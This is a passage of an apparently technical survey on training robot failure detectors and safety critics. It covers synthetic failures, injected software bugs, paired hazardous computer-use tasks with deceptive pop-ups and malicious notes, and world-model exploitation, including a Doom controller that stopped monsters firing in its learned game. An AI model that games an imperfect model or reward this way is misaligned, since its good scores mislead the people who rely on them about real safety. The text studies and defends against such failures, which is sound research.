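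One possible reason is that each source makes the other's shortcuts less useful. The arm's final position might give away a simulated failure, but it doesn't help identify a failure in a real recording where only the instruction has changed. The sources also cover different things, since one supplies failed grasps and the other real scenes. The amount of data may matter too, since the combined set is much larger than the 18,000 simulated or 13,000 real examples, and accuracy rose steadily with more data in a separate experiment. The comparison did not hold the amount of data fixed, so it cannot show how much each factor contributed.

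The 0.83 on UR5-Fail is the average of 0.77 on execution, where the controller produced the failures itself, and 0.89 on planning, where the developers made the failures with the same procedure as in training. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model without this training, also scored 0.77 on execution.

Better evidence comes from trials in which the detector triggered retries on a real arm. Without a detector, the arm completed 34 of 60 ordinary trials and 9 of 60 in which a person moved or swapped objects during the task. With the same vision-language model before fine-tuning, it completed 28 and 25, because the model often mistook successes for failures. With the fully trained detector, it completed 44 and 38. Training on edited failures therefore helped the model detect real ones, though it may also have learned shortcuts.

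The developers also checked whether their synthetic failures were of the right kinds. They ran an existing controller on 92 tasks, sorted three failed episodes per task by hand, and found a similar overall mix of failure types. Nobody scripted these "real" failures, but they happened in the RLBench simulator. The comparison therefore supports the choice of categories and their proportions, but it cannot show whether a synthetic missed grasp looks like one on a physical robot.

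### Detectors trained only in simulation

*AHA* (Duan, Pumacay and colleagues, 2024) trained a detector on 49,000 examples made by seven kinds of edit in the RLBench simulator, such as loosening the robot's grip partway or performing steps in the wrong order. The detector scored 70% on new tasks in the same simulator, 100% on 130 examples made with the same editing tool in another simulator, and 64% on failures of a real robot arm. The 130 examples were probably easy, because GPT-4o scored 97% on them after seeing only five examples. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence that a new simulator matters less than a new way of producing failures.

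Comparisons between papers are also unreliable. On the real failures, which come from RoboFail, Duan and colleagues measured GPT-4o at 55% to 57%, while *Guardian* reports 80% for the same model on the execution part of that benchmark. The two teams prepared the images and questions differently. When two measurements of one model differ this much, it is hard to attribute differences between detectors to their training data.

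*RoboFAC* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to answer eight types of question about videos of robots attempting tasks, including whether the task failed, where and why. Trained only on simulated videos, the model scored 82 to 85 out of 100 on four groups of simulated tasks and 69 on real ones. On the real videos, general-purpose models were slightly better at detecting failure but worse at most of the other questions. The simulated videos showed 8,960 failures and 1,160 successes, so a model that always answered "failed" would be right for 89% of them.

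Ye and colleagues discard failures with jerky motion or unexpected collisions as spurious. This removes jerks that are likely traces of the edit, but it may also create a coverage gap, because real arms do collide with objects. *Guardian* later tested their model and reports 2% accuracy on UR5-Fail's planning questions. Half of those plans are correct, so giving the same answer every time would score 50%. The model probably failed to answer in the required form, so the result is weak evidence of how well simulated failures transfer.

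Grislain and colleagues first adapted a vision-language model to simulated recordings with swapped instructions, then trained small classifiers on top of it with simulated data, real data or both. They tested the classifiers on 276 real recordings, half of which had false instructions. With two camera views, accuracy was 62% for classifiers trained on simulated data, 68% for those trained on both and 74% for those trained on real data alone.

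Adding simulated data therefore hurt here, while it helped in *Guardian*. The real training and test examples came from the same collection and the same kind of edit, which favours the classifiers trained only on real data. *Guardian*'s last three benchmarks involve other robots and mostly failures that no editing rule produced, so a wider range of training examples was more useful there.

According to the published figures, the simulation-trained classifiers caught 92% of the real mismatches but accepted only 32% of the real successes. Training in simulation had made them too ready to report failure in unfamiliar scenes. This casts doubt on another result, in which the simulation-trained detector caught 89% of 400 failures made in the style of *AHA*. That test set contains no successes, so a detector that always reported failure would have scored 100%.

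Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025) left another possible shortcut in the *FailSafe* data. They sent a simulated arm off course at one stage and kept the run only if the task then failed. Their successful runs were all undisturbed, so the data contain no run in which the arm strays and still succeeds, and any departure from the script predicts failure.

They had such runs available, because they had checked each proposed correction by sending the arm off course, correcting it and confirming that the task succeeded. Including those runs as successes would have weakened the link. Even so, the detector raised the average success of three simulated controllers, which made their own mistakes, by 4 to 23 points. The comparison did not include arbitrary nudges, which might also have freed a stuck arm.

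Even with better traces, edited scripts would still miss some real failures. *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (2026) uses simulated failures, such as a gripper that does not close, as well as recordings from a real warehouse, where books fall open and items spill their contents. Moving a waypoint in a script for placing a rigid block cannot produce either of these warehouse failures.

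### What injected bugs have in common with real ones

An earlier and larger version of the same experiment comes from software. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) studied models that flag functions containing a wrong variable, a wrong operator or swapped arguments. Developers had usually trained such models by inserting one or a few of these errors into each correct function. A detector of wrong variables was close to perfect on test bugs made the same way.

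Jingxuan He and colleagues then replaced the test's injected bugs with real ones from GitHub repositories. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, fell by 7 percentage points, and recall, the share of bugs found, fell by 56. When they also added correct functions until bugs were as rare as in the repositories, precision fell to 3%.

The first step changes only the bugs, so the lost recall comes from the generator. Randomly injected errors are poor substitutes for the mistakes programmers make. The second step changes only the base rate, the share of functions that contain a bug. Recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same, but there are now many more correct functions that could be wrongly flagged.

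In their detailed results, the detector trained only on injected bugs found 119 of 336 real wrong-variable bugs. Its precision of 3.4% implies about 3,350 false alarms among 61,539 correct functions, or 5.4% of them. With only 336 correct functions, the same detector would raise about 18 false alarms and have a precision of 87%. Even if it found every bug in the full test, with the same number of false alarms, its precision would be only 9%. The base rate therefore accounts for most of the fall in precision, and the missed bugs account for the rest. A safety critic has the same difficulty because a robot spends nearly all its time in safe states.

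Their remedy first trains the model on about 147,000 correct functions and the same number of copies with injected bugs. It then trains the model on 626 real bugs and about 119,000 correct functions from the same repositories. Like the two-stage training by source described earlier, this finishes on real data, but the second phase also teaches the model how rare bugs are. To separate the effect of real bugs from the effect of their rarity, He and colleagues repeated the second phase with injected bugs in place of the real ones. The table gives precision and recall on real bugs.

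| Training | Wrong variable: precision | Wrong variable: recall | Wrong operator: precision | Wrong operator: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected bugs, balanced | 3.4% | 35.4% | 9.7% | 49.1% |
| Then injected bugs, realistic rate | 35.6% | 6.3% | 26.9% | 5.9% |
| Then real bugs, realistic rate | 64.8% | 13.7% | 52.3% | 44.0% |
| All data mixed in one phase | 5.7% | 24.1% | 13.0% | 41.6% |
| Real bugs only | 0% | 0% | 47.7% | 25.9% |

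A realistic rate of bugs made the detector far more precise, but it also raised far fewer alarms. Switching to real bugs in the second phase improved both precision and recall, with recall for wrong operators rising from 5.9% to 44.0%. Mixing injected and real bugs in one phase worked badly because the injected bugs vastly outnumbered the real ones. Trained on real bugs alone, the wrong-variable detector never raised an alarm.

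The full method still found only 46 of the 336 wrong-variable bugs. A programmer may accept that in return for few false alarms, but a safety critic that missed 86% of hazards would be little use. Lowering the alarm threshold would catch more. Average precision, which summarises performance over all thresholds, was three to four times as high as with injected bugs alone or with mixed data, so the method did more than make the detector raise fewer alarms.

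Choosing better places to inject bugs also helps a little. In BugLab, an earlier system, one model learns to select bugs while another learns to find them. He et al. trained a different type of detector on BugLab's bugs. Its recall on real wrong-variable bugs was 51%, up from 36% with random injection, but precision stayed near 1%. Learning which bugs to inject can make them harder to find while still leaving them more common in the training data than real bugs are in real code.

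Real examples can have misleading labels too. He and colleagues ran their wrong-operator detector on other open-source projects and inspected 100 warnings. Only 6 were bugs, while 80 were about coding style. The training data included past style corrections labeled as bug fixes, so the detector had learned to flag style issues. After the team filtered out these patterns, 37 of 100 warnings were bugs.

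### Pairing each hazard with a harmless task

Paired generation gives every hazardous example a harmless counterpart that is otherwise the same. The injected bugs that He and colleagues used were already paired this way, with each buggy function matched to its correct original, so the detector could not succeed by learning that certain projects or programming styles contain bugs. It still lost 56 points of recall on real bugs, because the only difference within each pair was an artificial error.

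Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, apply pairing to computer-use agents, which operate a desktop through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. Their pipeline, SCOPE-Gen, first creates an ordinary task with an instruction, a starting state and a program that scores the result. It then adds a hazard, such as a deceptive pop-up, a fake website or a malicious note, while keeping the user's goal and the scoring program. A second program checks after every action whether the agent has triggered the hazard. The total reward is

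r = r_c × r_s

where r_c, between 0 and 1, measures how far the agent completed the task, and r_s is 1 if it never triggered the hazard and 0 otherwise. Every hazardous task must still have a safe way to finish, so an agent that simply stops loses reward.

Pairing each hazardous task with a harmless version prevents the application or the goal from predicting danger. If half the spreadsheet tasks are harmless, an agent cannot learn that spreadsheets are dangerous. But the added hazard can still have recognisable marks. SCOPE-Gen draws its pop-ups over the screenshot without changing the application underneath, and the harmless version has no such overlay. An agent could learn to avoid that style of box, then click on a malicious dialog that looks like part of the operating system. It might also refuse a genuine request to save a file. For another hazard, the pipeline puts unrelated login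 details into the instruction, giving the agent a clue before it looks at the screen.

The results do not show whether agents learned such marks. Kang and colleagues measured safety as the share of 300 test tasks in which the agent avoided completing a harmful action. Training on ordinary tasks alone gave 6.7%, and adding 460 successful runs through hazardous tasks raised this to 13.0%. Adding another 81 examples of refusing harmful or unsafe requests raised it to 66.3%. Keeping the refusals but leaving out the hazardous runs gave 67.7%, so the hazardous runs contributed almost nothing to the safety score in the full mixture.

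They did help the agent remain useful. When the team replaced them with more refusals, success on ordinary tasks fell from 49.7% to 43.2%, with almost no change in safety. The safety score counts refusals and accidental failures as avoidance, so it gives no extra credit for finishing a task safely. The experiment also trains an agent to act, so it does not measure how well a critic would recognise the hazards.

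A stricter design would pair each harmful edit with a harmless one. Each deceptive pop-up would be matched with one in the same style that the agent needs to click, and each robot thrown off course with one that recovers. Kang and colleagues already use this idea to test their scoring programs. In one spreadsheet task, they change two cells unrelated to the instruction and require the score to remain perfect.

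The delivery robot's developers could do the same. For every simulated fall with a heavy load on a steep kerb, they could add a run with the same load and kerb in which the robot drives slowly enough to stay upright. The critic could then no longer predict a fall from the added load alone. It would still have no training examples of people leaning on the lid.

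## Why optimization finds the errors of a model

An editing rule damages a run without optimizing for any goal. An adversary compares many disturbances and keeps the one most likely to cause a failure, while a policy compares many actions and keeps those that earn the most reward. If they use an imperfect model to compare options, they often choose one whose score the model overestimates. Researchers call this *model exploitation*.

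The same mechanism let actions with underestimated risk pass a critic's threshold in the earlier example of ten equally risky actions. As the optimizer compares more options, the largest error in an option's favour is likely to grow, and the option it chooses tends to fall further short of its predicted value.

### Equal risks that look unequal

Suppose the delivery company uses a world model to compare 100 sequences of disturbances, such as gusts and nudges. Each sequence would really tip the robot over 20% of the time. The model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

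The highest and lowest of 100 such estimates should lie about 5.015 standard deviations apart, according to *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, so the highest is about 12.5 points above the average and the lowest about 12.5 points below it. An adversary that picks the highest gets a sequence that appears to tip the robot 32.5% of the time, when the true rate is 20%. A cautious policy that could choose which sequence to face would pick one that appears to tip it 7.5% of the time, though its true rate is also 20%.

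The two picks would look like about 28% and 12% with only 10 sequences, and about 39% and 1% with 10,000. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) proves more generally that when we choose an option based on estimates, we should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even when the estimates are unbiased.

Running the chosen sequence again in the same model does not reveal the error, because the model makes the same error each time. A trial on the real robot would reveal it. A second model would also help if its errors were independent, but models trained on the same data often share errors.

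Optimization still helps when the options differ in true risk. If the true risks also had a standard deviation of 5 points, the adversary's pick would have an estimated risk of about 38% and a true risk of about 29%. On average, half of its apparent advantage would be real. As the true differences between the remaining options shrink, the errors have more influence on which one is picked.

A safety critic trained on the chosen sequences learns these errors as if they were facts about the robot. In 1,000 simulated runs of the sequence the adversary picked, the robot tips about 325 times, compared with 200 in reality, so at least 125 of the simulated falls, or 38%, are spurious failures. In 1,000 simulated runs of the sequence the policy picked, it tips only about 75 times, so the simulation misses at least 125 real falls. A critic that learns this 7.5% risk and blocks actions above 10% will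 miss the hazard and let the robot go ahead, although the real risk is 20%. Combining the two datasets does not cancel the errors, because they concern different sequences.

An adversary can also find errors that are not useful. In *PROWL* (2026), an adversary earned reward for a world model's prediction errors, which were meant to help improve the model. When only a weak penalty kept the adversary close to a reference policy, it swung the camera about twice as fast as more constrained versions did. This produced large errors but taught the model little about how its world works.

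### A game in which the monsters stopped firing

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) contains a well-known early demonstration of model exploitation. An agent played a level of the video game Doom in which monsters shoot fireballs from across a room. Its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counted as solving the task.

They first recorded 10,000 games played with random actions. One network learned to compress each frame, and a second learned to predict the next compressed frame and whether the agent would die. A small controller with 1,088 adjustable parameters then trained entirely on the second network's predictions of the game.

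In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the monsters from firing at all in some games. If a fireball did start to form, the controller could make it disappear by moving a certain way. Neither trick worked in the real game. The controller also received the prediction network's internal state as input, which made such tricks easier to find.

Ha and Schmidhuber then varied the *temperature*, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into each predicted frame. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one in 100 real games.

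| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controller was almost perfect in the learned game but scored slightly below random play (210) in the real one. The network predicts several possible futures, including some in which a monster fires. At a temperature of 0.10, it almost never switched to those futures, so no monster fired whatever the agent did. Because the hazard was missing from the learned game, any controller would have scored well there without searching for a trick.

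A higher temperature brought the fireballs back. It also made tricks that depended on an exact series of predictions less reliable. At 1.15, the learned game was harder than the real one, and the controller scored higher in the real game than in training. At 1.30, training became too difficult and the average fell, although the real scores varied much less.

With added randomness, a safety critic would learn partly from spurious failures, because agents in the more random game sometimes died for no apparent reason.

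### When longer planning makes plans worse

More recent models have the same weakness. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) studied planners that use a world model to search for actions leading to a goal. A standard planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted outcomes are closest to the goal, samples 300 more that resemble them, and repeats this for 30 rounds.

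In a task called Wall, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. The planner's best plan solved 56% of the problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling during the standard 30 rounds. After 10 rounds, 85% of the average difference in predicted cost between two candidate plans was real, compared with only 44% after 20. This is what we would expect from the disturbance example if the surviving plans become more alike while the model's errors remain.

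The team traced the problem to the training data, in which the recorded positions showed the agent moving only half as far as it did in the images. The model learned this mistake, but its error on held-out data was still normal because those data contained the same mistake. Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions raised success after 30 rounds from 39% to 82%.

The model's predicted costs were barely better than chance at identifying failed plans. When a failed plan was compared with a successful one, the failed plan had the higher predicted cost only 51% of the time on Wall and 55% of the time on a task with a robot arm. A more effective check inferred the actions from the predicted states and penalised plans whose actions did not match. It raised success on Wall to 76% without correcting the data.

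Exploitation was common but not universal. Of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved in some round, and the other six lost at most 8%. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual rewards on one simulated task, and suggests that a short prediction horizon and replanning at every step limited the damage.

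Exploitation can hide the failures that a safety critic has to learn about. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, trained walking policies inside learned simulators of a four-legged robot and tested them in a separate physics simulator. With three of the learned simulators, the robot fell in at most 0.2% of simulated episodes during training but in all 80 test episodes. The policies had moved into conditions far from the recorded data. The data also contained no falls, so the result reflects both exploitation and a gap in the data.

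A version with five predictors, which penalised the policy when the predictors disagreed, made the opposite error and predicted a fall in every episode. The problem may extend beyond one robot. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested seven world models and found substantial gaps in how they reproduced the failures of robot policies.

### Why an accurate model can still be exploited

*World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, recommends checking whether a learned environment preserves the ranking of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) builds a mathematical definition on the same idea. Let T be the real rules for how states change, and T′ the rules in the learned model. J is a policy's value, meaning its expected total discounted reward. The two sets of rules are exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

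J<sub>T</sub>(π) > J<sub>T</sub>(π′) and J<sub>T′</sub>(π′) > J<sub>T′</sub>(π)

In other words, π is better in reality and π′ is better in the model.

The main theorem applies to any policy set that contains some policy together with all sufficiently small changes to its action probabilities. On such a set, the model reverses the true ranking of at least one pair of policies, unless it ranks every pair correctly or either the true values or the model's values are the same for all policies. An imperfect model would rarely get the entire ranking right, so exploitation is essentially unavoidable. Restricting the set to policies that are close to optimal, or that nearly always choose the same action in a given state, does not avoid the problem.

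The proof works by trading two small changes against each other. Suppose a little more braking before kerbs adds 3 units of value in reality but 1 in the model, while a little more steering around them adds 1 in reality but 3 in the model. Both changes help in the model and in reality. But a policy that brakes a little less and steers a little more gains 2 units in the model and loses 2 in reality. Such a trade exists wherever the direction of change that improves the policy fastest differs between the model and reality. If the direction never differs, the proof shows that the two rankings must be identical.

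A tiny reversal may not matter in practice, so the theory also has a version with a tolerance, ε. It counts a reversal only if the gap between the two policies exceeds ε both in reality and in the model. For rewards between 0 and 1, the *safe horizon* is

H(ε, δ) = ½ · [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

Here δ is the model's largest error in the probability of any set of next states, over all states and actions. No reversal larger than ε can occur if the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most H. The effective horizon is 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

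Suppose the model is never wrong by more than one percentage point, so δ = 0.01. With ε = 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. At γ = 0.9, reversals are therefore smaller than 1 unit, out of a highest possible value of 10. At γ = 0.99, the highest possible value is 100, and the formula allows reversals of almost 50 units.

The proof that a longer horizon cannot be guaranteed uses an example that could describe a robot. An upright robot earns a reward of 1 per step, and a fallen one earns nothing and never gets up. One action is safe, and the other has a 1% chance per step of tipping the robot over. The model swaps their effects. At γ = 0.99, always taking the safe action is worth 100 in reality but about 50 in the model, while always taking the dangerous one is worth about 50 in reality but 100 in the model.

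The update rule for safety critics gives a similar result. In reality, always taking the dangerous action has a discounted failure probability of about 0.50, and always taking the safe one has a probability of 0. A critic trained in this model would swap these values. With a threshold of 0.2, it would block the safe action and allow the dangerous one, although the model is never off by more than one percentage point.

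High average accuracy is even less reassuring, because δ is the worst error. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) points out that a model can be 99% accurate on average but wrong about one crucial transition, which an optimizer can learn to visit repeatedly.

δ also does not determine how large the reversals are. In two examples from *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, the largest reversal was 0.66 for the model with δ = 0.81 and 4.35 for the model with δ = 0.64. Singh similarly found in practice that policies trained in 13 of 18 fine-tuned copies of a published simulator failed to walk properly, even though all 18 copies predicted both one and eight steps ahead more accurately than the original. Exploitation may not explain every failure.

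### What the theorem does not show about critics

The theorem compares policies, whereas a safety critic scores actions in particular states. But the theorem applies directly to risk when the only reward is a penalty for failure. Ranking policies by value is then the same as ranking them by risk, so an imperfect model will generally put some pair of policies in the wrong order.

That reversal may not affect a critic's decisions. If two policies have risks of 1.0% and 1.1%, a critic with a 20% threshold allows both, whichever it scores higher. A critic can also rank risks correctly and still be unsafe to use. If it subtracted 15 points from every risk above 15%, it would keep those risks in the right order but score a 30% risk as 15% and allow it.

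The theorem also proves only that a reversed pair exists, not that an adversary or a policy will find it during training, or that the critic will later evaluate the states involved. It assumes a finite number of states and actions, whereas a robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously.

### Repairing a model with judgements of realism

Most defences keep the optimizer away from uncertain parts of the model. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) try to correct those parts instead. Their method, *RENEW*, is designed to have people compare two short predicted clips and choose the more realistic one. The question has to be about realism because someone judging performance might choose a clip in which the agent reaches the exit of a maze by passing through a wall.

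The method treats the world model's own probabilities as a prediction of each choice. If ℓ(A) is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the events in clip A, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(ℓ(A) − ℓ(B))</sup>)

Training raises the probability the model gives to clips judged realistic. RENEW trains several copies of the model and collects most of these judgments for states where the copies disagree, since disagreement suggests that there was little data for those states. It measures the disagreement again after each round of training.

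The main test used mazes. The table shows the percentage of transitions the model predicted correctly before repair, after 1,600 comparisons from evenly sampled starting states, and after 1,600 comparisons chosen by RENEW.

| Maze size | Before repair | Even sampling | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
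| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

On a sliding-tile puzzle, 100,000 comparisons reduced the model's prediction error from 1.32 to 0.42 with even sampling and to 0.21 with RENEW. In Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, even sampling made the model slightly worse, while RENEW reduced its error by about a third. Training a model from scratch with even sampling took about a million comparisons to match the accuracy gained from 1,000 recorded transitions.

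A program that knew the true rules made every comparison in these experiments, so the results do not show how well the method copes with human mistakes. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction error and disagreement but did not test whether policies trained in the repaired models did better in reality. A maze model that is 97% accurate can still be confidently wrong about a few transitions, which puts δ near 1 and reduces the safe horizon to about 1 + ε steps.

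Disagreement can also miss errors that all the copies share. On the Wall task, Tian and colleagues penalised plans on which five models disagreed. This raised success from 39% to 61%, while correcting the data achieved 82%. Some errors would also look realistic to a person. Few people would notice simulated tyres that grip slightly too well, even if that decides whether the delivery robot tips over.

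## Safety critics trained on imagined rollouts

Some safety critics learn from rollouts generated by a world model. The model supplies both the states and the consequences of every action, so when it predicts a consequence wrongly, no real outcome corrects the error during training.

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduced the *latent safety filter*, the design that later work builds on. The filter is meant to prevent failures that are easy to recognise on camera but hard to express in equations, such as sweets spilling from an open bag.

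### How a latent safety filter works

The filter has several learned parts. An encoder compresses camera images and joint readings into a list of numbers called the latent state, z. A transition model predicts the next latent state, z′, from the current one and an action, a. A failure classifier, ℓ(z), gives a negative number if the state is a failure and a positive one otherwise. It learns from recorded images that people or a simulator have labelled.

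The critic, V(z), then learns from the rule

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max<sub>a</sub> E[V(z′)] }

High values mean safety here, the reverse of the risk estimates in earlier sections. V(z) is the lowest score the robot will reach if it acts as safely as it can from now on. If V(z) is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does. Because V(z) is a minimum over time, a good state later cannot make up for an earlier failure. Nakamura and colleagues add a discount factor in training so that the estimates converge.

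Suppose the delivery robot is rolling towards a steep kerb. The classifier scores its current state at 0.8, the state on the kerb at 0.3 and the state after tipping over at −0.6. If every action leads over the kerb, V is already −0.6. If the robot can still brake and reach a state with a value of 0.5, V is 0.5.

For each training run, the method encodes a randomly chosen recorded image, and the world model predicts what follows. At the same time, a fallback policy learns to choose the actions with the highest V. On a toy driving task, Nakamura and colleagues stopped each imagined run after 25 steps to keep it from drifting too far from the recorded data.

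When the robot is running, a task policy or a human operator proposes an action, and the world model predicts the next state. If V of that state is above a small threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over.

This works well with good data. In the toy task, the filter used images to keep a car clear of an obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states, compared with 246 for a version given the car's exact position. In a simulated task where a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over, the filter reduced failures from 36% to 20% across 50 trials. A critic that used the update rule of Srinivasan and colleagues in the same world model failed in 28% of trials at one threshold. At a stricter threshold, it failed in 22% and left 70% unfinished.

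### Where the world model's errors enter

The encoder may discard the feature that makes a state dangerous. The transition model may predict the wrong next state, and the critic then trains on that state's value. The failure classifier may misclassify imagined states that look unlike the images it was trained on. At deployment, the filter uses the same transition model to predict the outcome of the proposed action, so its check can repeat the error from training.

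The search for the best action makes some of these errors worse than others. Suppose the robot is on the kerb and all ten of its possible actions would tip it over. The model predicts this correctly for nine of them, with a value of −0.6, but for the tenth it predicts that the robot will be upright on smooth pavement, with a value of 0.9. The tenth action has the highest value, so V on the kerb is 0.3 instead of −0.6, and the approach to the kerb also looks safe. The critic's update rule therefore builds in the model exploitation described in the previous section. A false alarm about a single action, by contrast, has no effect on V as long as the model correctly predicts another equally safe action.

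The critic becomes too cautious when the model leaves out an escape that exists in reality. Nakamura and colleagues trained a model on recordings in which the car only drove straight or turned left. The resulting critic rated states as unsafe if the car could avoid the obstacle only by turning right.

### A car that jumps to safety

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives a clear example of a false escape. A toy car, seen from above, moves at constant speed and can only steer. It has to avoid a circle and a rectangle, but it never enters the rectangle in the training data.

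When the world model simulates the car driving into the rectangle, the next imagined image shows the car in a safe place outside it. The model was never trained on images of a car inside the rectangle, so it produces an image like the ones it was trained on. The failure classifier correctly labels this imagined state as safe, and the critic learns that driving into the rectangle is harmless.

This does more damage than an ordinary coverage gap, because a critic with no examples of the rectangle might rate entering it as safe or unsafe, but this one was trained on many examples in which entering it ends well.

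Seo and colleagues measured the effect in a version with one circular obstacle. The data contained 1,000 expert runs, which always turned away in time, and 50 runs with random steering, some of which hit the obstacle. The plain latent filter judged 30% of the unsafe states to be safe. UNISafe, their remedy, made this mistake for 5%. From 181 starting states in which the car faced the obstacle, the plain filter kept it safe 63% of the time and UNISafe 82%. Across all of the roughly 10,000 safe starting states, the plain filter did slightly better, at 98% against 97%, because most starts are easy.

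### Why checking the imagined state is not enough

A check that looks only at individual imagined states, and rejects those unlike the training data, cannot detect the car's jump out of the rectangle. The car lands in an ordinary place, and only the step that took it there is strange.

Seo and colleagues compared four checks in a world where the car fails if it strays more than 0.6 metres from a centre line. All 1,000 training runs stayed within that limit. Two checks estimate density, meaning how common a state, or a state together with an action, is in the training data. The other two measure how much predictions differ within an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same task.

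| Check | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states recognised | Test runs kept safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of the state | 56% | 99% | 64% |
| Density of the state and action | 87% | 98% | 77% |
| Spread of the ensemble's average predictions | 97% | 88% | 94% |
| Ensemble disagreement, as in UNISafe | 95% | 93% | 97% |

Including the action helps because the model's predictions can be unreliable when the action is unfamiliar, even if the state is familiar. The ensembles still kept many more runs safe, perhaps because density is hard to estimate when the latent state has hundreds of dimensions.

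### Treating uncertain predictions as failures

UNISafe trains five or ten small networks to predict the next latent state. Each starts from different random weights and gives its prediction as a bell curve, with a centre and a width. Where data are plentiful, the networks should agree. The disagreement, u, is

u = H(average of the curves) − average of H(each curve)

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If an outcome is truly random, every network should predict the same wide curve. The average is then no wider than each curve, and u is zero. If the networks have too little data, they may predict narrow curves in different places. Their average is then much wider than any of them, and u is large. The subtraction is meant to separate missing knowledge from ordinary randomness.

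The method then needs a threshold, ε, above which a prediction counts as unreliable. Seo and colleagues chose it using *conformal prediction*, a way of setting a threshold from held-out examples with a statistical guarantee. For one task with a robot arm, they held out 100 recorded runs and found, for each run, the level of disagreement that only 5% of its steps exceeded. They set ε to the 96th smallest of these 100 levels. If a new run comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones, there is at least a 95% chance that at least 95% of its steps stay below ε.

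This guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data. It does not establish what share of bad predictions the threshold will catch, because the held-out runs contain no unfamiliar transitions. Performance also depends heavily on ε. In the test with the centre line, raising it by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states recognised from 95% to 43%.

Finally, UNISafe replaces the classifier's score in the critic's update rule with

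min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive constant. Any step with a disagreement above ε gets a negative score and so counts as a failure, however safe the imagined state looks. In the kerb example, the networks would ideally disagree about the tenth action. The imagined escape would then score below zero and could no longer raise V.

This is a plausibility constraint on the generator. The world model can still generate the jump, but the critic no longer learns from it that the kerb is safe.

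### Results on blocks and a Jenga tower

In the main simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues trained the world model on 3,000 runs, both safe and unsafe, and tested each filter from 1,000 starting positions. The last column below shows failures as a share of attempts that ended in either success or failure.

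| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished | Failures among finished attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 41% |
| Plain latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 31% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 22% |
| UNISafe with the cruder ensemble measure | 54% | 18% | 28% | 25% |

The cruder measure, the spread of the average predictions, led to slightly fewer failures overall, but only because the arm often didn't finish. It does not separate randomness from missing data, so it also blocks steps whose outcomes are just noisy. The fallback policy took over in 51% of steps with this measure, compared with 38% for the standard version.

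The benefit also depends on the task policy. With a second policy, trained to imitate successful demonstrations, the plain filter raised failures from 44% to 51%. UNISafe lowered them to 15% but left 28% of attempts unfinished, compared with 4% without a filter.

In the hardware test, a robot arm had to remove a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. The world model learned from 720 recorded runs, 90 of which ended in failure. Seo and colleagues then replayed the actions from 50 runs that had brought down the tower and let each filter intervene. The tower fell in 82% of the replays with the plain filter and in 8% with UNISafe, even though the plain filter had a higher threshold to make it intervene sooner.

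All the replayed runs were failures, so a filter that froze the arm every time would have scored perfectly. UNISafe overrode only 19% of the steps, and an operator using it could still carry out careful, safe moves, so it did more than stop the robot. But the replays don't measure how often it raises false alarms, and the blocks in the tower were always arranged in nearly the same way.

More failures in the training data can make the remedy unnecessary. On the toy car task, Seo and colleagues varied how many randomly steered runs they added to the 1,000 expert runs. Accuracy below is the average of the share of safe states and the share of unsafe states that the critic judged correctly.

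| Random runs added | Share of training states that are failures | Plain filter | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 79% | 93% |
| 50 | 1.1% | 84% | 93% |
| 100 | 1.9% | 75% | 92% |
| 500 | 6.7% | 97% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 11.3% | 97% | 97% |

UNISafe helped most when failures were rare, as they usually are for a real robot. With no failures, the plain filter did no better than chance.

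### Learning the edge of the data

A critic trained with UNISafe learns from two kinds of failure: states that the classifier labels as failures and steps that the ensemble flags as unfamiliar. The second kind marks where the recorded data end, which may not be where the danger begins. If the delivery robot has never driven over a wooden footbridge, every imagined crossing could count as a failure, even if the bridge is safe. The critic would then have learned the limits of its generator instead of the hazard.

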